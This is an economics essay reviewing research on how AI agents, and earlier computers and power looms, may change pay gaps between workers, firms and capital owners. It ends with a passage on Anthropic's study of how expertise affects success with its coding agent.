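A pay gap can narrow because the people at the bottom earn more or because the people above them earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that levelling technologies can do both, so they do not count them as clearly good for workers. They sort technologies into five types and illustrate most of them with electrical work:

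- Labour-augmenting technologies make workers better at their existing tasks, as when an electric cable stripper replaces a manual one.
- Capital-augmenting technologies improve existing machines, as when a faster cable stripper replaces an older model.
- Automation technologies take over workers' tasks, as a cable-installing robot would.
- New task-creating technologies, such as fibre optics, require expertise that was not needed before.
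- Expertise-levelling technologies let less expert workers do tasks that more expert workers do now.

In this scheme, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. Levelling technologies help people entering a field but may devalue the expertise of those already in it.

Aircraft mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that tells an untrained person which part to inspect and how to repair it. Airlines would no longer need certified mechanics and would stop paying for their skills. Pay would fall even if airlines hired more people. The pay gap between mechanics and unskilled workers would narrow, but workers would lose a route to a well-paid job.

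Proponents reply that an occupation's pay is a poor guide to the pay of the people who move into it. Suppose ten accountants earn $40 an hour and ten clerks earn $20, and AI enables five of the clerks to do accounting. Competition lowers accountants' pay to $34, while the remaining clerks, now scarcer, earn $22. The established accountants each lose $6 an hour, and a study of accountants' pay alone would show only that loss. But the five former clerks earn 70% more, the other clerks earn 10% more, and the group's total pay rises from $600 to $620 an hour.

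Althoff and Reichardt's main results support this reply, since pay at the bottom rises a great deal while pay at the top stays about the same. But established experts avoid a loss in those results only because augmentation and automation raise their productivity enough to offset the new competition. Simplification alone would lower average wages, and the offset can easily disappear once adoption costs are included. Levelling is therefore most likely to help workers overall when it comes with large productivity gains and when people whose expertise loses value can find other work.

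### Where agent-operating skill would fit

None of these models lets workers differ in how well they operate agents. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, that skill has no role in automated tasks. Once AI can do a task, firms buy it for 27% less than human labour would cost, and no one spends time specifying or checking the work. Their five skill groups include some relevant abilities, such as instructing others and quality control, but leave out seven O*NET skills that fit none of the groups, including monitoring and critical thinking, which resemble checking an agent's work.

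The adoption cost comes closest to agent-operating skill, because it lets some people get more out of AI than others. But it depends only on how quickly a person learns, and the differences are small. After this cost, the fastest learners keep 78% of their output and the slowest keep 72%, an advantage of about 8%. Althoff and Reichardt report similar results when they halve or double the differences between groups. Modest differences in agent-operating skill would therefore probably not stop pay gaps from narrowing, but a skill that doubled some people's output might.

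Hosseini and Lichtinger's model treats everyone who qualifies for an occupation as equally productive in it and does not explain who adopts AI. Both papers also keep the list of tasks fixed, so directing agents cannot become a new part of anyone's job in their models.

Autor and Thompson's framework suggests that directing agents could raise or lower an occupation's pay, depending on how much expertise the work requires. In their data, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them, relative wages tended to fall in occupations that gained inexpert tasks, as they did in those that lost expert tasks. If accountants came to spend much of their day giving agents instructions that anybody could write, accounting would become easier to enter and its pay would fall. If the new work were mainly choosing checks that expose an agent's mistakes, and this took longer to learn than the rest of the job, accountants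 would become scarcer and their pay would rise.

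## The view that the gains go to leading firms and owners

Economists in the third camp think that comparing expert and ordinary workers misses where the gains go. Workers usually earn money from their skill through a firm that has customers. When agents make those workers more productive, the firm may keep the extra income, use it to cut prices and win customers from rivals, or pay much of it to its AI supplier. Ide and Talamàs's model rules out most of these outcomes because its firms make no profit.

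### How the labour share can fall when no firm's does

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, apply Rosen's idea about individuals to firms. In their model, a firm's labour share is the share of its costs that goes to wages divided by its markup, which is its price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. A firm with a higher markup therefore pays a smaller share of its income to workers. The most productive firms tend to have the highest markups, because their low costs let them undercut rivals without passing on the whole cost advantage to customers.

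Suppose two accounting firms each have value added (sales minus purchases from suppliers) of $100 million a year, and wages make up 72% of costs at both. The leading firm has a markup of 1.6, so 45% of its value added goes to workers. The ordinary firm has a markup of 1.2, so 60% goes to workers. Together they pay workers $105 million of their $200 million in value added, or 52.5%.

Then a comparison website makes it easier for clients to switch, and $60 million of business moves to the leading firm. That firm now pays workers 45% of $160 million, or $72 million, while the ordinary firm pays 60% of $40 million, or $24 million. The workers' total falls to $96 million, or 48% of the combined $200 million, even though each firm's labour share and every accountant's skill have stayed the same.

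In the full model, competition also forces both firms to cut their markups, which raises their labour shares. If the markups fell to 1.5 and 1.125, the labour shares would be 48% and 64%. Workers' overall share would still fall, to 51.2%, if $60 million of business moved, but it would rise to 53.6% if only $30 million did. Autor and colleagues show that the overall share falls only if productivity is more skewed towards a few firms than in the Pareto distribution, which economists usually assume. They cannot observe the distribution of productivity directly, so they look at how sales and payrolls changed.

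### What happened in American industries

Autor and colleagues studied 676 US industries in six sectors, with about 80% of employment, using Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16 percentage points. About 13 of those points came from business moving between surviving firms, towards those with low payroll shares, and only about 3 came from a fall in the average surviving firm's own share. Firms that closed lowered the sector's payroll share by 5 points, and new firms raised it by 5.

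The census has no reliable value-added figures for the other sectors, so the comparison uses payroll as a share of sales. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Shift between surviving firms | Entry and exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
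| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transport, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

In all six sectors, sales shifted towards firms that spend a smaller share of their revenue on payroll. But the average surviving firm's payroll share rose in five of them, and in retail and wholesale this offset most of the shift. Measured as payroll over sales, the labour share fell substantially only in manufacturing. In the national accounts, which use value added instead of sales, it fell in every sector except finance.

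Labour's share also fell most where the largest firms gained the most share of sales. When the top four firms' share of a manufacturing industry's sales rose by 10 percentage points more than in other industries over five years, payroll's share of value added typically fell by about 1.5 points more. The link appears in all six sectors and is almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. It disappears when Autor and colleagues measure concentration by employees instead of sales, because many leading firms sell a lot with few workers.

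Weaker enforcement of competition law could also have let large firms raise prices and profits. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the industries that concentrated fastest also had faster growth in productivity and patents. In manufacturing, value added per worker grew faster where concentration rose faster, but payroll per worker did not grow detectably faster, so the extra output did not mainly benefit the average employee.

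### Why computers favoured large firms

Computers often did not help small firms catch up, partly because much of the cost of software is fixed. Suppose an inventory system costs $1 million a year to build and maintain, and cuts a firm's other costs by 2%. It pays for itself only if those other costs are above $50 million a year. A firm with $500 million in other costs would save $10 million with the same system.

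Information technology (IT) also makes it easier to copy a good way of working. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe firms that use IT to copy their most efficient site's routines to all the others. In census data on about 5,000 American firms, IT investment raised sales but had smaller and less certain effects on employment, so labour's share fell. The largest firms benefited most because they had more sites and markets to copy the routines to. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen (2017) found that proprietary IT, which rivals cannot simply buy, accounts for much of the rise in concentration.

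Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019) argue in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* that IT gives large firms another advantage by making them easier to coordinate. They found that the larger a French firm is, the more IT it uses relative to labour and other capital, from businesses with a few workers to multinationals. When IT became cheaper, costs therefore fell most at large firms, which could cut prices and take a larger share of the market. In their model, cheaper IT explains about half of the rise in French concentration from 1990 to 2007 and about half of the shift towards firms with low labour shares.

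Yet France's overall labour share did not fall, because increases within firms offset the decline of about 4 percentage points caused by the shift between firms. Lashkari and colleagues find that IT works best together with other inputs, so when IT gets cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on workers. Agents might not have this effect, because they can do workers' tasks.

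### Did employers or skills widen pay gaps?

If leading firms shared their success with staff, pay for people with the same skills would increasingly depend on where they worked. *Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price and colleagues, 2018) seems at first to confirm this. It used tax records for American employees and found that two-thirds of the rise in earnings inequality from 1978 to 2013 was between firms and one-third within them.

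Pay gaps between firms can grow without any employer changing what it pays for a given skill. Suppose two firms each employ one person at $20 an hour and one at $60, so average pay is $40 at both. If the two $60 workers end up at one firm and the two $20 workers at the other, the averages become $60 and $20. All the inequality is now between the firms, though each person's pay is unchanged.

To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues followed workers who changed employers. If a firm pays everyone a premium, a worker's pay should rise on joining it and fall on leaving. They found no increase in how much these premiums varied between firms. High-paid workers increasingly joined high-paying firms, and workers with similar pay increasingly worked at the same firms. Differences that people carry from job to job explain 68% of the rise in inequality, and Song and colleagues suggest this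 may reflect growing rewards for skill.

This weakens the claim that individual skill is the wrong thing to focus on, at least for pay before 2013. The evidence that leading firms gained sales and that workers' share of income fell is much stronger than the evidence that pay came to depend more on the employer.

### What a firm has that agents cannot copy

The AI version of the argument starts from the second camp's prediction that agents bring weaker workers closer to the level of stronger ones. If good work becomes easy to get, customers have less reason to pay extra for it, and firms have to compete on something else. Two accounting firms may run identical agents, but one has 20 years of client records, a name that banks trust and a workflow already rebuilt around the agents. Economists call these complementary assets because they become more valuable as AI improves.

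Chen and Meng (2026) model this in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*. They assume that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, as when a novice and an expert ask a chatbot for the same draft and then edit it. If one accountant completes four reconciliations a day and another eight, and AI adds four to each, the ratio of their output falls from 2 to 1.5.

Firms differ in their data, computing power and organizational know-how. Chen and Meng assume that AI makes these assets more important in production. By their estimates, a firm with ten times a rival's assets earns about 2.1 times the rival's profit before AI and 5.2 times afterwards. The gap widens but does not grow without limit, because profit still rises less than proportionally with assets.

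The wider profit gap affects pay only if firms share profits with their staff. Chen and Meng assume that a firm with 1% more profit pays 0.2% more for the same worker. In the ten-to-one example, the richer firm's pay advantage then grows from about 16% to 39%. Pay gaps within occupations shrink by about a fifth, while gaps between firms grow.

These effects nearly cancel. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everybody has the same income to 1 when one person has it all, rises by only 0.005. Chen and Meng chose their model's settings to match six figures, including this increase, so it is not an independent finding. When they leave it out of the figures to match, the model gives a fall of 0.009. Their evidence that AI equalizes workers comes from studies of chatbots and coding assistants, not from agents that carry out long jobs.

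The result also depends heavily on how much profit firms share. If a firm with 1% more profit paid only 0.07% more, the Gini coefficient would fall by 0.012, and at 0.25% it would rise by 0.015. More sharing raises wage inequality, but Chen and Meng's calculation leaves out the profits that owners keep. If firms shared nothing, wages would be at their most equal and owners would receive the whole gain. The result is also in tension with Song and colleagues' finding that the gaps between American firms' pay premiums had not widened while leading firms pulled ahead in sales.

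Differences in skill at operating agents would undermine the assumption that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If the stronger accountant uses agents to complete eight extra reconciliations and the weaker one completes two extra, their totals rise from 8 and 4 to 16 and 6, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.7. Chen and Meng accept that AI can amplify experienced people's judgment in work such as complex legal strategy. A firm can also hire the people who are best with AI. According to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), leading firms are taking a growing share of AI specialists who change jobs. Scarce skill may therefore widen the gaps between firms.

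Data may be the hardest of these assets to share. *Data and Inequality* (2026) models data as information that helps firms forecast, and finds that wages rise as more firms gain access to it, if capital and labour complement each other. But a company that controls the data may prefer to sell to only some firms, since access is worth less to each buyer when every firm has it. In the case that best fits the evidence on production, this restriction can harm workers.

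### Owners of capital and of AI models

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026) that pay could become more equal while incomes become less equal. When AI takes over a task, some of the income from that task moves from workers to the owners of capital. Leigh cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Most of that gain goes to households that already own a lot, and it compounds. Over 20 years, $1 million grows to $2.2 million at 4% a year and to $3.2 million at 6%.

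For example, one household might earn $50,000 in wages and own nothing, while another earns $100,000 and has $2 million invested at 4%. Their incomes are $50,000 and $180,000, a ratio of 3.6. If AI raises the first household's wages to $60,000 and leaves the other's unchanged, the wage ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. But if the return on wealth also rises to 7%, the second household's income reaches $240,000 and the income ratio rises to 4. The income ratio rises only if the return exceeds 5.8%, so Leigh's conclusion depends on how much AI raises returns as well as on who owns the wealth.

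Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so investing in them instead of factories or housing reduces demand for labour. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment, and stresses that capital is divided very unequally among its owners.

The owners of leading AI models might gain the most. Factories bought their own electrical machinery and offices bought their own computers, but many businesses now rent AI from a few companies. Leigh compares these companies to toll roads, because they could charge every bank, law firm and shop that depends on them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise expects income from AI services to be more concentrated than income from other capital. Income from capital is already more concentrated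 than income from skills, because wealth can grow without limit and pass to heirs, while skills vary within limits. The higher concentration of AI income is an assumption about the future.

### Could cheap agents help small firms instead?

Renting AI can also remove the advantage that fixed costs gave large firms. The $1 million inventory system was not worth buying for a shop with costs of $500,000. If a supplier offered the same 2% saving and charged half of it, the shop would save $10,000 and pay $5,000. In a speech for the Australian Treasury (2026), Leigh described a restaurant that uses AI to improve its ordering and a sole trader who uses it to prepare a grant application. Gölles's nine agents, which support one person in presales, do work that might otherwise need several employees.

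Small firms have gained from IT before. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) found that industries that invested more in IT had smaller firms on average in the years that followed. Studies of later data found the reverse. The kind of technology may explain part of the difference, because Bessen's result concerns systems that firms keep to themselves, and software that anyone can buy doesn't give a firm the same advantage over its competitors.

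Chen and Meng's model, which assumes that using AI well takes more of a firm's own assets than ordinary production does, produces the same result for AI. If open-source models made AI a cheap commodity, the effect would reverse, and the Gini coefficient would fall by 0.014 to 0.019 even with their usual assumption about profit-sharing.

Competition among the companies that make models could likewise keep their prices low. If several offer similar models, a business can switch when one raises its price, which pushes prices towards the cost of the computing. But few competitors may survive. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

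Some economists also doubt that large firms keep much of what they gain. ITIF (2024), a US technology policy think tank, points out that the top 1% of corporations have taken a growing share of sales since the 1960s while their profit rates have stayed about the same, and concludes that they passed the gains on to workers and consumers. But a steady profit rate is not enough to determine how much each group received, and the owners of a growing firm still earn larger profits. Autor and colleagues also estimate that average markups in manufacturing rose considerably, although some of that increase may have paid for software and other investments that the census does not record.

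Firms could remain unequal even if they all use cheap models. If agents need years of client records to do good accounting, the firm with those records keeps its advantage. But if agents can learn what they need from a new client's files in an afternoon, a one-person firm can compete for the same work, and most of the savings from using agents are likely to reach clients through lower fees.

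## What computers did to the pay of those who could use them

Office computers are the nearest precedent for AI agents. They spread through American workplaces in the 1980s, when pay gaps were widening fast. College graduates earned 38% more than high-school graduates in 1979 and 55% more in 1989. If people can earn a lasting premium for skill at using a new machine, those who learned to use computers early should have earned one.

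### Computer users and pencil users

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared the hourly pay of Americans who did and did not use a computer at work. The share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. In 1989 users earned 38% more than non-users, but they were also better educated. Among people with similar education, experience and other characteristics, the gap was 21%. It fell to 14% when Krueger compared people within 44 occupational groups, and to 11% when he also held industry constant.

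Krueger tentatively concluded that most of the remaining premium was a reward for computer skills. The average premium rose slightly as computers spread. It should have fallen if employers had simply given the first computers to their best staff, because later users would have been more ordinary workers. Krueger also estimated that the spread of computers explained between a third and a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s. The paper, published in a journal in 1993, became the most direct evidence that computers had widened pay gaps.

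DiNardo and Pischke, in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1996; journal version 1997), repeated the analysis with three German surveys of just under 30,000 workers each, which also recorded the other tools people used. The pay premium for using computers was close to the American one, but so were the premiums for using much simpler tools.

| What the worker used or did | Difference in hourly pay, compared with similar workers |
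|---|---|
| Computer | +11% to +17% |
| Telephone | +12% to +14% |
| Pen, pencil or other writing material | +11% to +13% |
| Calculator | +9% to +13% |
| Sat down for most of the day | +10% |
| Hammer, screwdriver or other hand tool | about −10% |

DiNardo and Pischke argue that all these variables pick out office jobs and the kind of people who get them, since pencils did not cause the rise in inequality and sitting down does not raise pay. Within detailed occupations, the gaps shrank to between 30% and 50% of their original size, but the pencil premium also remained. In response to Krueger's point about timing, they suggest that personal computers may have reached highly paid staff later than specialists, in which case the average user would not have become more ordinary.

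Their other test concerned computer skills. In a competitive market, a scarce skill should raise workers' pay even in jobs that do not use it, because they could take the skill elsewhere. In the 1979 survey, about two-thirds of those with computer skills did not use a computer at work, and they earned about 14% more than similar workers. But no employer would pay that much for an unused skill unless the worker was worth the extra pay for some other reason. DiNardo and Pischke suggest that people who had learned computing by the late 1970s may have been unusually enterprising, and that employers were paying for that.

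Following the same people over time removes fixed differences of this kind. DiNardo and Pischke cite a French study by Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz in which computer users earned 7% more than similar non-users, while workers who started using a computer gained less than 1%. In a British study, about two-thirds of the premium remained. But everyone in it was born in the same week, so the researcher could not separate the effect of computers from the faster pay growth that skilled people see as they gain experience.

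A pay premium for using AI agents would have to pass the same tests. If a survey found that accountants who run agents earn 15% more than those who don't, we would want to know whether accountants with a second monitor also earn 15% more, and whether the agent users' pay rose after they started, before crediting the agents. The survey would also have to measure how well people operate agents, not just whether they use them.

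Even if people who use AI agents earned no more than those who don't, agents could still be changing everybody's pay, for instance by lowering the fees all accountants can charge. Likewise, DiNardo and Pischke's critique leaves open whether computers raised demand for educated workers in general, including those who never used one.

### The race between education and technology

Economists usually study that broader effect with an idea from Jan Tinbergen, who described the pay gap between more and less educated people as the outcome of a race between technology, which keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, and schools and universities, which keep raising the supply. The gap widens when demand grows faster and narrows when supply does. In 1992, Katz and Murphy turned this idea into a model they could estimate, and Goldin and Katz applied it to more than a century of American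 data in a 2008 book.

In the model, graduates and other workers do different work that can partly replace each other's, and each group's pay equals what one more worker adds to output. The relative pay of graduates then comes to

relative pay = (D ÷ S)^(1/σ)

S is the ratio of graduates to other workers. D is an index of relative demand, which rises when technology shifts work towards graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other. Most estimates of σ are around 1.5.

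Suppose that graduates earn 1.5 times as much as others, that σ is 1.5, and that technology raises D by 40% over a decade. The change in the pay ratio then depends on how much the relative supply of graduates rises. If it rises by 20%, graduates end up earning 1.66 times as much as others. If it rises by 40%, the ratio stays at 1.5, and if it rises by 50%, the ratio falls to 1.43.

American history has examples of both outcomes. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) describes how most young Americans gained access to high school from about 1910. The extra pay for a high-school education and for clerical work then fell steeply until 1960, even though demand for educated workers was growing in factories and offices. After that, growth in the supply of educated workers slowed. Average schooling at age 30 rose by almost 0.8 years per decade between the cohorts born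 in 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade between those born in 1951 and 1993. Comparing the years after 1980 with 1939–79, Katz attributes three-quarters of the change in the trend of the college pay premium to slower growth in supply and a quarter to faster growth in demand.

Autor, Katz and Krueger estimated that computers may explain 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, according to *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The timing complicates this explanation. Most of the growth in inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, according to *Computers and the Wage Structure*, but Krueger's figures show that fewer than 10% of American establishments had a personal computer in 1984.

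The number of computer users relative to non-users rose by about 83% between 1984 and 1989. By the formula, a true skill premium could have held steady only if relative demand for computer skills had grown just as much. Krueger thought this plausible because computers had become so much cheaper and more useful. DiNardo and Pischke's explanation does not require demand to have kept pace with supply.

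Skill at directing agents could spread faster still, because it doesn't require a four-year degree. If the share of accountants who could direct agents well rose from 10% to 30%, their number relative to other accountants would almost quadruple, and demand for them would have to keep pace to preserve their pay premium.

### The narrowing of the last decade

The race model explains recent history less well. Katz finds that American wage inequality rose from 1980 to around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since, though it remains high by historical standards. The rising return to education explains 75% of the growth in inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33% between 2000 and 2023. Much of the rest comes from widening gaps among graduates, including the rise of the top 1%. The college premium has been flat since 2015, while the model predicts it should have kept growing. *Labor Day 2025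 the Great Crash of the Economists* (2025), an essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, treats this as a failure of the whole theory. Katz keeps the framework but thinks it needs changes to handle remote work, AI and the way jobs bundle tasks.

The college wage premium may now be falling. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín report a drop from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). If these figures are logarithms, as is usual in economics, graduates went from earning about 87% more than other workers to about 78% more. In the race model, the drop implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series going back to 1914.

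After 2022, wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, which employ many graduates. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín calculate that this accounts for about 28% of the fall, though they describe the link as noncausal. The economist Tyler Cowen does not think AI is driving the change. Katz lists remote work, tight labour markets and inflation as other possible reasons why the data have diverged from the model's predictions since the pandemic.

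### Why computers replaced some workers and helped others

The race model divides workers only by education. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane looked instead at what computers do, and argued that they replace people in routine tasks, meaning those for which a programmer can write down every step, such as adding up a ledger or sorting cheques. In abstract work, such as deciding whether a client's explanation makes sense, computers supply information cheaply, which makes people more productive rather than replacing them. Computers could do little of the manual work that depends on moving around an untidy world, such as cleaning an office.

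Many routine jobs sat in the middle of the pay scale. As Katz explains in the accompanying slides, computers therefore polarized the demand for labour, shifting it away from routine clerical and production work and towards jobs that paid more or less. The largest effect on an accounting clerk's pay came from the tasks that computers took over. The clerk's skill with the software mattered less, which helps explain why economists had trouble finding a reward for computer skill as such.

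AI learns from examples instead of written rules, so the boundary between routine and abstract tasks does not apply to agents as it did to computers. Some occupations gained from computers because their work was hard to codify, but that may not help them gain from agents.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that large American firms that used more computers also tended to reorganize work so that teams and individual employees made more of the decisions, and to introduce new products and services. Each of these three changes raised output more when the firm had also made the other two. Firms that made these changes also employed more skilled workers, and computers raised the demand for skill most where the firm had also reorganized.

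Suppose an accounting firm puts every client's records on screen. If clerks must still send each unusual payment to a manager, the manager remains the bottleneck and the firm gains only faster typing. If clerks may settle the payment themselves, clients get an answer the same day, but the firm now needs clerks with enough judgment to decide. The firm benefits from the technology by reorganizing, and that raises its demand for skilled staff. This probably applies to agents as well, since a firm that lets people delegate to agents but keeps its old chain of approvals will have the same bottleneck.

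### The weavers' long wait

The power loom is old enough that researchers can follow the skill of operating it from its invention to maturity. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, studied the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where in 1842 firms began to assign each weaver three looms instead of two. Until then, most weavers were literate farm girls from New England who worked at the mill briefly. Afterwards, firms increasingly hired local people, including Irish immigrants and workers who could not read.

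Literate workers learned the looms faster, but local workers stayed longer. Suppose a literate weaver works at half speed for three months and leaves after a year, while a local weaver works at half speed for six months and stays for three years. Over their whole stay, the literate weaver averages 88% of full output and the local one 92%. If a third loom doubles the time it takes to learn the job, the averages fall to 75% and 83%. A mill therefore gains more from hiring people who will stay when the machines are harder to learn. Bessen found that hiring this way had not been profitable before 1842, and that the advantage of being literate declined over time.

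Bessen (2008), *More Machines or Better Machines?*, finds that much of the labour that technical change saved in nineteenth-century weaving came from what weavers learned rather than from new inventions. Yet weavers' pay grew little for decades after power looms arrived and rose strongly only late in the century, as Bessen describes in *Learning by Doing* (2015). In the early years, mills used different machines and methods, so an expert weaver from one mill was worth little more to another than a beginner, and employers had no need to bid for that kind of skill. Once machines and methods became standard, experienced weavers could take their skill to any mill, and mills had to pay for it.

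Standardization helps a skilled operator in that way, but it also makes the skill easier to learn. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) models this second effect. In the model, college-educated workers learn new technologies first, and their lead fades as the technologies age, so the college premium depends on how many of the tools in use are new.

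*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (NBER, 2026) traces 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. When a technology first appears, 57% of the jobs associated with it require a degree, compared with 34% after 80 years. Between 25 and 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, close to 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In the paper's model, this wave raises the college premium by 32% between 1980 and 2010, after which the premium levels off. In an earlier version, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025), new technologies explain only about a quarter of the increase in demand for graduates since 1980.

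Evidence on individual jobs also suggests that the pay premium for new work fades. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares the pay of Americans whose job titles were new to the census list, such as "cybersecurity analyst", with that of similar people in older jobs. Between 2011 and 2023, technology-linked titles that the census had added since 2000 paid about 9% more. Those added from 1980 to 2000 paid about 4% more, and those from the 1970s paid nothing extra. The newest titles could simply be better jobs, but titles with no link to technology show the same decline, which makes fading the likelier explanation.

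Workers who learned new kinds of work early kept some of the benefit, though the lasting gain was small. Those who held new kinds of jobs in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than otherwise similar workers, whatever job they held by then.

The accounts of Bessen and of Hassan and colleagues can both be right, because they concern different gaps. Standard looms raised the pay of ordinary weavers, while literate weavers' advantage faded, which narrowed the gap between operators. For agents, the closest parallel to the early mills may be a company whose agents run on its own files, permissions and rules. An employee could become very good at directing them and find that the skill is worth little to other employers. Standard tools would let workers take the skill elsewhere, and would also let more people learn it.

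### Bicycles for the mind

Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, a tool that lets people go further with the same effort. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models computers and AI together to explain why computers widened inequality while most early studies of AI find that it narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

In the model, a person improves a piece of work step by step, using three abilities. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgment is the ability to know what to do with a result. For example, a doctor with the right diagnosis must still choose a treatment. A tool replaces implementation skill, but it makes opportunity judgment more valuable because each opportunity takes less effort to act on.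 It usually makes payoff judgment more valuable too, unless people cut their own effort so much that the work gets worse.

If two accountants with the same payoff judgment each find four ways to improve a client's cash forecast, a simplified version of the model's formula gives each improvement a value of s + θ/s, where s is the accountant's implementation skill and θ is the quality of the tool. The second term is larger for the weaker accountant because the tool saves them more effort. If the stronger accountant's skill is 1 and the weaker one's is 0.5, their forecasts are worth 4 and 2 without a tool. With a tool of quality 0.25, they are worth 5 and 4, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.25.

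Now suppose both have a skill of 1, but one finds eight improvements and the other finds four. Their forecasts are worth 8 and 4 without the tool, and 10 and 5 with it, so the difference grows from 4 to 5.

Agrawal and colleagues find that if people differ enough in implementation skill, a tool narrows inequality at first, then widens it as the tool improves and differences in judgment come to dominate. They suggest that the evidence on computers reflects the later stage and the evidence on AI the earlier one. They also describe a student debate competition with results that fit the idea that both effects occur at once. An AI tool made the weaker debaters' arguments clearer and helped the stronger ones with credibility and refutation.

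The model explains less about computers than it appears to, because it measures inequality by the variance of earnings, which grows when differences in dollars grow. In the example of the two equally skilled accountants, the ratio of their earnings stays at 2. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can raise absolute inequality while lowering relative inequality. But the college premium and the 90–10 wage ratio, which both rose, are relative measures. The loss of routine jobs and the slower growth in the number of graduates explain those increases more directly.

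Studies of computers followed pay across whole economies for decades, while most of the AI studies that Agrawal and colleagues cite compare the output of people doing the same task, often in one workplace and soon after the tool arrived. The same technology could widen pay gaps across an economy and still narrow output gaps within a task, as computers may have done if they helped the slowest typists in an office most.

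The model fits agents least well in its account of full automation. Agrawal and colleagues assume that an automated system works with judgment fixed in advance, which at best equals a person's. A small shortfall in judgment then leads to far fewer improvements. Someone with an 80% chance of spotting another improvement each time makes four on average, while a system with a 72% chance, a tenth lower, makes only 2.6. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that progress could make full automation less attractive, because better tools also make human judgment more productive.

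A spreadsheet fits that assumption, since it never suggests a better forecast. An agent can look for improvements itself, and its judgment can get better from one model to the next. If its chance of spotting an improvement rose from 72% to 76%, it would make 3.2 improvements, closing more than two-fifths of the gap with the person. At 80% the gap would be gone, and a client would have reason to pay for the accountant's judgment only where the accountant found something the agent had missed.

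## Whether directing agents is a distinct and unequal skill

Skill at directing agents can widen pay gaps only if some people are better at it than others, and not merely because they know the work better. Suppose two accountants give the same job to agents and one gets better results. That accountant may know more accounting, be good at managing any assistant, human or not, have used the software longer, or have a better model. Employers already pay for accounting knowledge and management ability, so agents would mostly increase the existing rewards for those skills. A lead from practice may last only until others have practised, and anyone who can pay for the better model can get the same advantage from it.

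Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for skill at directing agents in its own usage records, while academic economists have given many people the same task and compared the results.

### What users bring to a coding agent

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs programs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read and classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals.

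Claude listed the decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction. In such sessions, people mostly state the goal and judge the result, which correspond to the specifying and checking parts of agent-operating skill.

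Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used the software, but states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it mishandles, counts as an expert.

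The strictest measure, "verified success", required Claude to judge that the user had achieved the goal and to find hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Anthropic then compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
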